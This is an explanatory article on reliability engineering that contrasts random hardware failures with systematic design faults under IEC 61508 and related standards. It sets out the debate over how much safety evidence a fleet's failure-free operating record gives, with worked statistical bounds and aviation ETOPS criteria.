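# Systematic and random failure, and how much safety evidence a fleet's operating record provides

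## Random hardware failures and systematic design faults

Reliability engineers divide failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time in one physical copy of a product, because something in that copy has worn or decayed. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the manufacture or the procedures for use. If the mistake is in the design, every copy has it and will fail the same way in the same circumstances.

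The division matters because people commonly argue that a system is safe based on its past use. An aircraft maker can point to millions of flight hours on one type, or an AI company to billions of conversations with one model, and say that the accident people feared has not happened. Engineers call this an operating record, meaning the total use of all copies of a design (in hours, miles, demands or conversations) and the failures observed in that use. A long, clean operating record is good evidence that the copies don't break down often. It is harder to judge how much evidence it provides about the design they share, and engineers disagree about this.

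### The two definitions

The usual reference for both terms is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the equipment that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The first version came out in 1998 (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*), and the standards for railways, cars and process plants build on it. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on November 13, 2026, and the proposed changes include new definitions for classes of software related to artificial intelligence (IEC, 2026).

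The standard's 2010 wording, which Ladkin (2018) reproduces in *Systematic and random error in systems*, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from some degradation mechanism in the hardware. IADC's *Random Failure* takes an example from an ISO technical report: the spring in a relay, a switch that a small current opens and closes, flexes at every operation and eventually snaps. The springs in two relays from the same box will snap at different times. With enough relays, these differences average out, so the standard's notes describe equipment with many components as failing at predictable rates but unpredictable times.

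A systematic failure follows deterministically from a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Suppose the program in a pump's controller divides by the difference between two pressure readings. If the readings are equal, the program divides by zero and the pump stops. Fitting an identical controller doesn't help, because it runs the same program. The standard's notes say that repair without modification usually leaves the cause in place, and that an engineer can bring about such a failure by simulating its cause.

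The pump program also illustrates four terms. The design fault is the faulty division, which is in every copy from the day of delivery, whether or not it has ever done any harm. The trigger condition is the equal readings. The failure is the event that follows, when the pump stops doing what its owner requires. The operational profile is the set of frequencies with which different inputs and circumstances occur in real use. Equal readings might occur every week at a plant where the pump often idles but never at one where it always runs hard, and at the second plant the program would look perfect despite its design fault. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers began to replace relays in the 1980s, one objection was that software faults could stay hidden for a long time before particular operating conditions triggered them.

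The word "random" causes some trouble here. Ladkin warns that the standard does not use it as statisticians do: "It means that your kit breaks." Software doesn't break in that sense, so under IEC 61508 every software failure is systematic, and it is tempting to conclude that statistics has no business with software at all. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects that inference. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input, but the process that presents the input may well be random. The randomness then comes from the operational profile and owes nothing to decay. (Other engineers still hold that design faults have no meaningful failure rate.)

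The practical difference is clearest when a designer duplicates a part for safety. If two relays each fail independently once in a thousand demands, both will fail together about once in a million. Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, points out that the probabilities can't be multiplied this way for systematic faults, because an error in the software specification makes the duplicated parts fail at the same moment. A second copy of the pump program, given the same readings as the first, therefore adds no safety.

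### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how rarely they must fail, using four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some safety functions run continuously as part of normal operation, while others act only in an emergency. For continuous functions, each SIL corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The right-hand column below converts these bands into years, counting 10,000 hours to the year for simplicity, as *Concepts and Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand) does.

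| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

For functions that act less than once a year on average, the standard instead uses the probability of failure on demand. That probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and falls to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Lundteigen reports that some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic and don't use it, while railway signalling depends on it. The standard allows no claim better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The chapter on Bernoulli and Poisson modelling notes that even the rates in the SIL 4 band are strange to describe as frequencies, since the systems generally run for far fewer hours than those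 rates imply between failures.

It would be natural to read the table as covering every way a system can fail. Lundteigen and Rausand tie the bands to random hardware failures. For systematic failures a higher SIL means stricter rules on how to write the specification, program the software and test the result, and no number comes out at the end. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, from a company that certifies safety equipment, explains how this came about. The standards committees decided to count random failures in the rate calculation and to leave systematic ones out, on the thinking that a change could fix a systematic failure permanently. So a SIL 3 controller comes with a calculated failure rate for its circuits and with evidence of careful work on its program. (Some safety standards do also let a component qualify as "proven in use" on the strength of its operating record,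 under conditions.)

### What a clean record shows about wear

For random hardware failures there is a simple way to get from a clean operating record to a number. Assume that failures occur independently of one another and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Cut $T$ hours of operation into $n$ short slices. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about $\lambda T/n$, so the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is $(1-\lambda T/n)^n$, and as the slices get shorter this approaches

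$$P(\text{no failures in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda = \ln(20)/T$, which is about $3/T$ because $\ln(20)$ is 2.996. If the true rate were higher than $3/T$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

(The bound does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below $3/T$. A probability for the rate itself requires some opinion about the rate from before the record came in, and the derivation used none.)

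If a thousand pumps each run for a thousand hours without failing, they accumulate a million hours, and the bound on the rate at which pumps wear out and break is 3 per million hours. This falls within SIL 1 on the scale above. Lowering the bound to the upper edge of SIL 2 would take three million hours without a failure, and lowering it to the upper edge of SIL 4 would take 300 million. A single pump would need about 34,000 years to run for 300 million hours, but a fleet of 100,000 pumps would need only about four months to accumulate them, which is why large fleets look attractive as a source of evidence.

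The result depends on both assumptions, and the constant rate is the weaker of the two for pumps. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) describes how a product's failure rate usually follows a bathtub curve: high at first while defective copies drop out, then flat, then rising as parts age. The constant-rate model describes only the flat part. To keep a product in that part, manufacturers have to run new parts before delivery so that the weak ones fail early (a "burn-in"), and owners have to replace old parts before ageing sets in. A thousand-hour trial lasts about six weeks. If the pump's bearings typically last 20,000 hours, the trial provides almost no evidence about them, however many pumps take part, and anyone who applies the figure of 3 in a million to the pumps' third year will badly underestimate the failure rate.

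That limitation is easy to see, and running some of the pumps for longer would fix it. The control program is a different problem. All thousand pumps run identical copies of it, and it too has now run for a million hours without a failure. Is the bound on its failure rate also 3 in a million hours?

A million hours of operation across a thousand pumps arguably does provide evidence about faults in their shared program. The pumps ran in different plants, and the program processed a wide variety of pressure readings, so if equal readings were at all common, some pump should have stopped. But the program might also contain a counter that overflows after 1,200 hours of running. No pump has run that long, so the million hours don't test the counter. If the pumps all started together, each has run for 1,000 hours, and they would all stop in about eight days. The formula can't be used to choose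 between these interpretations because it assumes that a thousand copies of one program provide a thousand independent trials, which is the point in dispute.

### Where the two kinds blur

Random and systematic failures are harder to tell apart in real hardware than in the pump example so far, where the parts wear and the program doesn't. Suppose 200 of the thousand pumps have bearings from a bad batch, made of steel that was too soft. Each bearing fails from fatigue at a different, unpredictable time, so its failure counts as a random hardware failure. But the cause lies in the manufacturing process, and the remedy is to change that process, as it would be for a systematic failure.

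In *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, Thomas lists correctable mistakes that show up as failures scattered at random, including poor component quality, inadequate protection against freezing, and a failure to anticipate heavy vibration. (IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of the standard.) He contrasts these with an actuator too weak to close its valve against the pressure, which will never close it. Schäbe draws much the same distinction among design errors. Some lie dormant until an outside influence triggers them. Others, such as an undersized part, create a weak point that then wears out in the ordinary way, so the design error in effect introduces a random failure mechanism that a sound design would have excluded.

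There is also an argument that all random failures are really systematic. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* makes it for computer chips. Early failures come from manufacturing defects that better screening would have caught, and parts that wear out too soon were the wrong choice for the job. For failures in mid-life, the chipmaker's engineers might well find, when they take a returned chip apart, that a wider track or denser metal at one spot would have prevented the failure. Goble, in *HP Automation Safety*, went as far as the headline "All failures are systematic". The Analog Devices paper raises the possibility that "random" might just describe failures whose cure would be unpalatable, such as a move to a more expensive fabrication process, in which case the boundary between random and systematic would depend on the budget.

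This seems to prove less than it appears to, because a failure can have a findable cause and still affect one copy at a time. Every chip of a given design has the same narrow track, but the exact thickness of the metal and the temperatures it is exposed to vary from chip to chip, so the chips fail one by one and an engineer can count the failures and estimate a rate. How much an operating record shows depends on whether the copies fail independently, and finding a cause afterwards doesn't settle that. The soft bearings are an intermediate case. They fail at separate times, but one pump with a bad bearing is a sign that others from the same batch have them too, so the thousand pumps are not quite a thousand independent trials.

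The official definitions also have a gap. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, raises the case of a few stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The flip is physically random, but it doesn't meet the definition of a random hardware failure because nothing has degraded. IEC 61508 classes every other failure of a safety system as systematic, so a literal reading puts the flipped bit in the same category as programming errors.

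Published failure rates depend on which failures are classed as systematic. Thomas complains that vendors treat plugging, corrosion, freezing and operator error as systematic and leave them out, so the failure rates on SIL certificates are frequently ten times lower than those users record in the field. He recommends including both random and systematic failures in the calculation. exida's *All Systematic Failures are Random* (2016) likewise recommends counting every real failure until new records show that a change has eliminated that type.

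Those remedies depend on counting failures, though, and the pump program hasn't had any. The distinction between random and systematic failures is also clear for the program, because its copies don't vary as metal parts do. They are identical bit for bit, so they all contain the same design faults.

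## The view that design faults have no meaningful failure rate

Some engineers conclude from this that a program has no failure rate to estimate. A program given the same input in the same internal state does the same thing every time, and it doesn't wear out. A design fault causes a failure only when its trigger condition arises. A figure such as 3 failures in a million hours would then describe only how often users produce that condition, not a property of the program.

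The pump controller shows why people find this view persuasive. The same program stops the pump every week at one plant and never at another, so neither rate looks like a property of the program. The faulty division is a property of the program, and it is either present or absent.

Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, wrote that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't". In Tudor's view, unpredictable surroundings don't make the program's execution random. Coq (2016), in *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, argued that once engineers have found a systematic fault, they can set up a test in which the software fails 100% of the time, but they can't do the same with hardware such as a relay spring that has yet to wear out.

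The view that design faults have no meaningful failure rate covers two claims that are easily confused. The strong claim is that software has no failure rate at all. The weaker claim is that it has one in a given setting, but nobody can predict it. The notes to IEC 61508, in the wording that Ladkin reproduces, make only the weaker claim. They state that engineers can't accurately quantify systematic failures because they can't easily predict the events that lead to them.

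### How standards deal with design faults

Engineers who can't calculate a rate for systematic failures can still try to make fewer mistakes and catch more of them. IEC 61508 requires methods for doing this, including quality management, principles of safe design, safety analyses and testing. According to Schäbe, groups of experts compiled these methods from their own experience. The aim was to make systematic failures rare enough to neglect compared with random ones.

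Airliner regulation has a similar structure. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, a failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Manufacturers can test simple systems exhaustively, but complex systems have too many states to test, or states that nobody can list. For these the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which the manufacturer defines the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse a failure would be, the more rigorous this work has to be.

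For software, the circular refers to DO-178, a standard from the aviation body RTCA. According to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015), complying with this standard had for about two decades been the primary way to get software approved for commercial aircraft. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, assigns software to levels but includes a warning that a level does not imply any failure rate.

The committee had examined methods for estimating the probability of errors that remain after verification, hoping to set numerical requirements. It concluded that the results weren't trustworthy enough for that purpose, according to the 1992 edition, DO-178B, which Holloway (2013) quotes in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*. Under DO-178B, a manufacturer could still propose a reliability model if it explained its reasons and the regulator agreed. DO-178C gives no guidance on such models either, and it drops the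 sentence about proposing one. Holloway thinks one could read the deletion as a further loss of confidence.

Tudor has cited the DO-178C passage in support of the strong claim. Ladkin (2016), in the same discussion as Coq, objects that the passage doesn't deny that software reliability exists. It rejects predictions based on "developmental metrics", such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects. Hours of operation aren't such a metric, so the passage doesn't settle how much evidence an operating record provides.

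The US military standard MIL-STD-882E also states that an assessment of software risk can't rest solely on severity and probability, as quoted by LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools.

### The objection to statistical models of software

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) makes the fullest case for this view. Daniels and Tudor wrote it when industry was pressing regulators to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software in safety-critical systems on the basis of its service history. They object to modelling a program's runs as a Bernoulli process, in which each run is like a toss of the same biased coin. They accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is the same every time.

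One of their examples is a 16-bit counter that overflows, like the one the pump program might contain. It goes up by one at each run, so the first 65,535 runs are certain to succeed and the next is certain to fail, which means there is no single failure probability to estimate from the record.

Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. A large fleet would make the operating record more misleading. With 100,000 copies, the fleet would accumulate 3.5 billion hours without a failure, and on the day before every copy failed, the $3/T$ formula would put the failure rate below one failure per billion hours.

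Daniels and Tudor also point to features that ordinary use may never activate. Excel 97 contained a hidden flight simulator that opened after an unusual sequence of keystrokes. An attacker can hide code in a program in the same way, and the program may work normally for years until the attacker's chosen conditions arise.

Daniels and Tudor add that defects cluster. If ten components contain ten defects between them, the most likely arrangement is that two components contain all ten. An engineer who finds one defect should therefore expect others nearby. They know of no model of software failures over time that takes this into account. For similar reasons, they don't treat 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since repaired, as equal to 10,000 hours with none.

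Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the model's conditions. Anyone who uses the model has to define a trial, including the program's starting state. If engineers reset the memory before each trial, earlier trials can't push the counter towards its limit. In the other example, the date is an input, and a record of only past dates supports no conclusion about future ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, likewise call the failure to sample the dates properly a "textbook mistake".

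These replies work well for a planned test, where engineers can reset the memory and set the clock to any date, but less well for a fleet's operating record. Nobody resets a fleet of working pumps between demands, and ordinary use can't include future dates. It can also be hard to know what the inputs are. Ladkin retells a case in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals around a ship in the North Sea and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer had said the radar didn't use those signals, but one small component inside it turned out to take its timing from them.

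Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption of a constant probability of failure might hold for a software interlock that consists of pure logic and keeps no memory of earlier runs. This exception is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because if such an interlock can have a constant probability of failure, determinism alone doesn't rule out failure rates. The dispute is then about which programs and settings satisfy the assumptions.

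### Design faults in hardware

The argument from determinism fits hardware less well, and a dispute over the wording of IEC 61511 shows why. Under IEC 61508, a systematic failure must follow from its cause "in a deterministic way". The second edition of IEC 61511 drops that phrase and instead requires that the failure come from a pre-existing fault and consistently occur under particular conditions.

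Thomas argues in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* that the new wording includes failures that are partly random. If a designer specifies too low a temperature rating for a device, it will fail more often, but nobody can predict when. Yet IEC 61511 still advises engineers to leave systematic failures out of SIL calculations. Thomas accepts that strictly deterministic failures don't suit statistical modelling, but objects that the same advice now covers failures whose frequency users could measure. Thomas says that failures considered "difficult to quantify" have gradually come to be treated as failures that "don't need to be quantified".

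Practice isn't consistent either. Engineers routinely quantify common-cause failures, in which several parts fail together for one reason, although most of these are systematic. Thomas also finds IEC 61511 inconsistent about operating records. According to one passage, field experience can hardly yield estimates for systematic failures, but according to another, the main reason to review a component's prior use is to gather evidence that it has few dangerous systematic faults.

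Schäbe identifies two ways a systematic hardware fault can affect a probability calculation. If a part carries a heavier load in service than in the laboratory, it still has a failure rate, but a different one. If a designer fails to isolate railway equipment from the high voltage that powers the trains, the equipment fails as soon as the voltage reaches it, and the laboratory figures are worthless.

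Schäbe says that nobody knows how to describe systematic failures with probabilistic models, and that for some of them no such model works. This is close to the view of Daniels and Tudor, but Schäbe also accepts that the circumstances that trigger a design fault can arise at random.

In Schäbe's analysis, the required methods are also meant to preserve the conditions under which the calculated rate for random failures is valid. They do this unevenly. For example, of the standards Schäbe compares on burn-in, only IEC 61508 and the car standard ISO 26262 mention it, and they require it only at their higher levels.

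### Evidence for the required methods

If a program has no measurable failure rate, the case for its safety rests on the methods engineers used to write and check it, and those methods need evidence too. Daniels and Tudor cite aviation, where about 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. They report that in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly.

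Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, though a loose one. Daniels and Tudor are inferring from the record of past programs that the same process will produce a safe program next time. To make the argument rigorous, they would have to show that most of those systems achieved a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and that DO-178B was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next program will achieve it too. That estimate would depend on the number of systems, which is far smaller than the number of flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini would welcome such an estimate as part of a larger argument, but expect that this evidence alone would leave too high a chance of a catastrophic failure during an aircraft type's lifetime.

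The aviation record also omits an important class of design faults, which is errors in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor therefore don't count the crashes against DO-178B, and they call requirements the weak link. But IEC 61508 lists errors in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure. For judging whether the aircraft is safe, the errors in the software's requirements were design faults, and the required methods didn't prevent them.

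Daniels and Tudor put more hope in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. They cite a 2018 trial at Warwick University on six automotive functions into which the organisers had inserted 48 errors. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a tool from Tudor's own company, D-RisQ, each found all 48. The D-RisQ tool also found an unplanted 49th error and was 60 to 80% faster. The trial is good evidence that the tool saves time, but weaker evidence that the proofs made the software safer, because the human reviewers also found every planted error.

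People who work with the standards are cautious about how well the methods work. Holloway (2015) wrote in *Software Safety Assessment* that nobody could yet tell whether DO-178C had solved the known problems with DO-178B, and that engineers would begin to find out only after using DO-178C many times. Schäbe says there is no strict proof that the measures for each SIL are sufficient.

IEC 61508 doesn't fully follow this view. Daniels and Tudor note that it recommends probabilistic testing of software, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. An optional annex lists how much failure-free operation each level needs, up to 3 billion hours for SIL 4 at 95% confidence. According to *Against Software Reliability?*, few engineers use this option. Such testing has worked at more modest levels. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than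 once in a thousand demands, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

### The value of a fleet record on this view

Squair, an engineer in the 2013 discussion that Holloway joined, drew the most extreme conclusion about operating records. If nothing in a program's present environment triggers its fatal fault, the program will run without failure for an hour or a thousand years. Squair therefore gave one hour of operation as much weight as a thousand hours in the same environment, and asked why engineers shouldn't call the program proven after the first. On this reasoning, the pumps' million hours without failure provide no evidence that the control program is safe, and neither would another billion.

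The argument assumes that the surroundings never trigger the fault, but an assessor doesn't know this at the start. If equal pressure readings occur about once a week, the first hour will probably miss them and a thousand hours will almost certainly include them. The longer record rules out some faults, but it can't rule out the 29 February fault if all the pumps run between March and the following January, however many pumps there are. The view is defensible if it claims only that extra hours of the same routine soon add little evidence, and Squair did leave some room for a "proven in use" argument.

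Aviation regulators give service history more credit than that. For failures of medium severity, the FAA usually accepts a satisfactory record on similar equipment, together with a review of the design and installation. It may accept such a record even for catastrophic failures if the system is very simple and its design and operating conditions closely match those of that equipment.

Refusing to give any credit for an operating record also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors measure conditions in chemical plants and other industrial processes. Their software hasn't caused a failure in decades, but the company wrote it before IEC 61508:2010 existed. To use the sensors in a new safety application, the company would nominally have to rewrite the software under the standard's rules. The new program would have the required documentation but hardly any operating history, and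 it might well contain a bug or two that the old one didn't. If the old program's record counts for nothing, the company has no reason to hesitate before replacing it.

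## The view that failure-free operation counts as a statistical test

Other engineers would count the sensor company's record as evidence. They treat each run of a program in ordinary use as a test, so a long series of runs without failure limits how often the program can be failing. Ladkin reports that the British nuclear industry and many professional statisticians accept this reasoning for emergency reactor shutdown systems, which UK rules require operators to evaluate statistically.

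### How a deterministic program gets a failure probability

The pump program always treats a given pair of pressure readings the same way, but nobody knows which readings will come next. If 1 in 50,000 of the pairs at some plant are equal, the next pair has a 1 in 50,000 chance of stopping the pump. More generally, let $q(x)$ be the probability that real use presents the input $x$, and let $F$ be the set of inputs that the program handles wrongly. The probability of failure is

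$$p = \sum_{x \in F} q(x),$$

which is the share of real use that falls on those inputs.

The program and its specification determine $F$, and the operational profile gives $q$, so $p$ describes a program in a particular setting. A record from one plant may therefore be useless at another. The statistical view makes this dependence on the setting part of the definition of $p$, while people who deny that software has a failure rate treat it as an objection.

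In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin pictures the operating record as an urn. Each run of the program adds a ball labelled with the input, white if the output met the specification and black if it didn't, so a common input appears on many balls. A ball drawn at random has a fixed chance of being black, even though each input always has the same colour. The chance stays fixed only if each ball goes back into the urn after the draw. For a program, this means that every run starts from the same internal state.

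### How long a clean record has to be

A program with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. As in the bound on the pumps' wear-out rate, the assessor sets this probability equal to a small number $\alpha$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p},$$

which is about $3/p$ for 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$) and $4.6/p$ for 99% ($\alpha = 0.01$). A target of one failure in a thousand demands, like the one at Sizewell B, therefore takes about 3,000 clean demands or 4,600. For a program that runs continuously, hours replace demands and the bound is $3/T$ again.

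IEC (2000) applied these formulas to existing software in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the part of the standard that describes techniques. The annex gives the following amounts of failure-free operation for each safety integrity level.

| Level | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
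| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Another published version of these figures is ten times smaller throughout. SIL 4 in continuous use covers dangerous failure rates from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ per hour, and the annex requires enough hours to show the lower rate. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) tabulates the hours needed to show the higher rate, only 300 million at 95% confidence, which is enough to place a program somewhere in the SIL 4 band. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests that the annex may be stricter because the component is only one part of a safety function, and the committee may have allotted it a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate.

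*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out a further problem with the columns for demands. For continuous use, IEC 61508 limits the same rate that appears in the formula. For functions that act on demand, it limits average unavailability, the share of time in which the function couldn't respond. A program that is always ready has an unavailability of zero, however often it responds wrongly. Demands handled without failure put an upper limit on the chance of a wrong response, which is arguably what an owner cares about but isn't the quantity the standard defines.

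The annex also includes a different kind of calculation, which treats the operating record as an exhaustive test. In the example, a program has run 7.5 million times at several sites, and 4,000 distinct tests would cover everything it does. The assessor counts only one run in a hundred as a proper independent test, leaving 75,000. If each of these is equally likely to be any of the 4,000 tests, the chance that at least one test was never performed is about 3 in 100,000. Counting one run in a hundred is conservative, but assuming equal likelihood is not, because real use exercises some functions thousands of times a day and others once in ten years. Discounting all runs by the same factor doesn't correct for that difference.

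### The figures for cars

ISO 26262, the car standard, also accepts a component as proven in use. Its formula allows for failures in the record:

$$t_{\text{service}} = t_{\text{MTTF}} \times \frac{\chi^2_{CL,\,2f+2}}{2}$$

Here $t_{\text{MTTF}}$ is the average time to failure that the manufacturer wants to demonstrate, $CL$ is the confidence level, $f$ is the number of failures, and $\chi^2$ is a value from a standard statistical table. With no failures, the fraction reduces to $-\ln(1-CL)$, so the formula agrees with Annex D.

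According to Analog Devices, however, ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to 1.2. A manufacturer then needs 12 million failure-free hours to show a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, compared with 30 million under Annex D. By the same formula, a rate of $10^{-8}$ takes 120 million hours and $10^{-9}$ takes 1.2 billion.

At 70% confidence, a component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing, compared with 5% at 95% confidence. The effect on the claimed rate is smaller. Twelve million failure-free hours would support a claim of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour at 95% confidence and $10^{-7}$ at 70%, a factor of 2.5, whereas adjacent safety integrity levels differ by a factor of ten.

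A fleet's record can still count as evidence after a single failure, but at 95% confidence the operating time needed to demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour rises from 30 million hours to about 47 million. Some engineers reject this for systematic failures and insist on fixing the cause and restarting the count from zero. The Analog Devices engineer sees many problems with this approach, including that it is hard to tell whether a failure in the field was systematic. ISO 26262 avoids that problem by counting random and systematic failures together.

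### The conditions on using a record

Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free hours is easier than showing that the result is meaningful, so the standards set conditions. IEC lets an assessor combine experience from several sites only if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar, and failures are effectively reported and documented. The runs must also be statistically independent, which is open to doubt when thousands of copies share one design.

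The rule about versions exists because any change to a program can make it fail on inputs it used to handle correctly, and the record contains no runs of the changed code. In a mailing-list post titled *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, Ladkin describes applicants who show an assessor numbers from the Annex D table and ask for approval, sometimes for an operating system that has been through many versions. He wanted the annex to warn in big red letters that this doesn't work. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call the annex's information sparse and sometimes misleading.

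The condition on the operational profile protects against a change in $q$. Ehrenberger's *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile* gives the example of a program with four paths, which are possible routes through the code from start to finish. The program has completed 30,000 runs without failure, so the upper bound on its failure probability is 1 in 10,000. Only 3,000 of those runs took the fourth path, so the bound for that path alone is 1 in 1,000. A new customer will use the fourth path 80% of the time, and Ehrenberger's formula raises the overall bound to 6.9 in 10,000. (A cruder calculation, 80% of 1 in 1,000, gives 8 in 10,000.) The bound rises even though the code has not changed, because 27,000 of the 30,000 runs took the other three paths, which the new customer will use only 20% of the time.

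Ladkin thinks "similar" is too weak a word for how closely the two operating profiles must match. A particular combination of inputs puts some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop performing their safety function. The vendor's operating record will usually contain no such episodes. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the program will occasionally fail, even though the two profiles differ in only one point.

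IEC's separate rules on field experience require records of the operating hours, the users, the period of use and the exact version. Without these records, a vendor might count all the hours since delivery, even for spares sitting in a warehouse. This error is fairly harmless because the bound changes only in proportion. If 30% of the thousand pumps never left their boxes, the true bound is 4.3 failures in a million hours instead of 3. A more serious error is to credit hours to functions that never ran. IEC gives the example of a self-test routine that looks for hardware breakdowns. If no hardware broke down during the recorded period, the routine never had to detect anything, so the record doesn't test it.

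Failure detection has to be perfect for the formula to hold as it stands. If users report only a fraction $d$ of failures, a clean record limits the rate of reported failures, $d\lambda$, to $3/T$, and the limit on the true rate is

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{dT}.$$

If only one failure in ten is reported, the bound is ten times worse. Analog Devices lists several reasons failures go unreported. A backup may take over so smoothly that nobody notices the failure, users may not bother to report minor failures, and a software glitch may disappear on restart.

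The requirement for a known starting state excludes more software than it first appears to. Ladkin considers a company that wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without failure. The formula for hours assumes a constant failure rate, but an operating system may be microseconds from a crash that earlier events have made inevitable. The company could instead treat each session, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial. The input would then be everything that happened in the session. Probably no two sessions are alike, and Ladkin can't see how anyone could show that future sessions will match past ones. Ladkin concludes that the exercise is close to infeasible, although Annex D names operating systems as a particularly suitable case.

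This argument seems too strict in requiring future sessions to repeat past ones, since two samples from the same distribution needn't share a single value. But the company still has to show that past and future sessions come from the same distribution, and it has little hope of checking that with inputs this long and varied.

Simpler programs can meet the condition. A reactor's shutdown system acts on a short stretch of readings and then resets its memory. Ladkin also describes a controller that responds when a temperature rises too fast. It has to store recent temperatures, so it isn't strictly free of memory. But an assessor can treat the recent sequence as one input, because nothing older affects the result. Both programs do one job and are far smaller than an operating system or an AI model.

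The IEC standard also has a much easier test. A developer may cite field experience as one measure for avoiding faults if the specification hasn't changed and the component has run in ten systems in different applications, for at least 100,000 hours and at least one year. Even with no failures, 100,000 hours only shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 per hour, which isn't low enough for SIL 1. The ten different applications may well be stronger evidence than the hours, since ten sets of engineers will have used the component with a wider range of inputs than one would.

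### Engine shutdowns and long flights over water

Aviation regulators give no numerical credit for software, but they do rely on fleet records for engines. A twin-engine airliner needs special approval for any route with a point more than 60 minutes' flying time on one engine from an adequate airport, according to the FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008). The FAA has run a programme for such flights since 1985 (notice in the Federal Register, 2003). The main danger is that one engine stops over an ocean and the other stops before the aircraft can land.

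One way to gain approval is through service experience. Under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the world fleet of that aircraft with that engine must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours. Its rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over the past 12 months, must also be low enough for the length of diversion:

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
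| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

A manufacturer in the first row whose rate is above 0.02 must also list corrective actions that would lower it to 0.02. The fleet's rate must also stay low after approval, under a regulation that ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces in its training material.

When approval relies on the fleet's record, the manufacturer must also assess the aircraft's other systems and fly a test with an engine inoperative. A new type can instead gain approval with no fleet record, through design analysis and extensive testing, or with a record of 15,000 engine-hours and most of that testing.

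Engine shutdowns are common enough to be treated statistically. At the limit of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. That minimum is slightly too short to demonstrate the strictest limit, 0.01, because even with no shutdowns the 95% upper bound would be 0.012. But 200 twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 1.6 million engine-hours annually. At a rate of 0.01 they would have 16 shutdowns a year, enough for a worsening trend to show up within a year or two.

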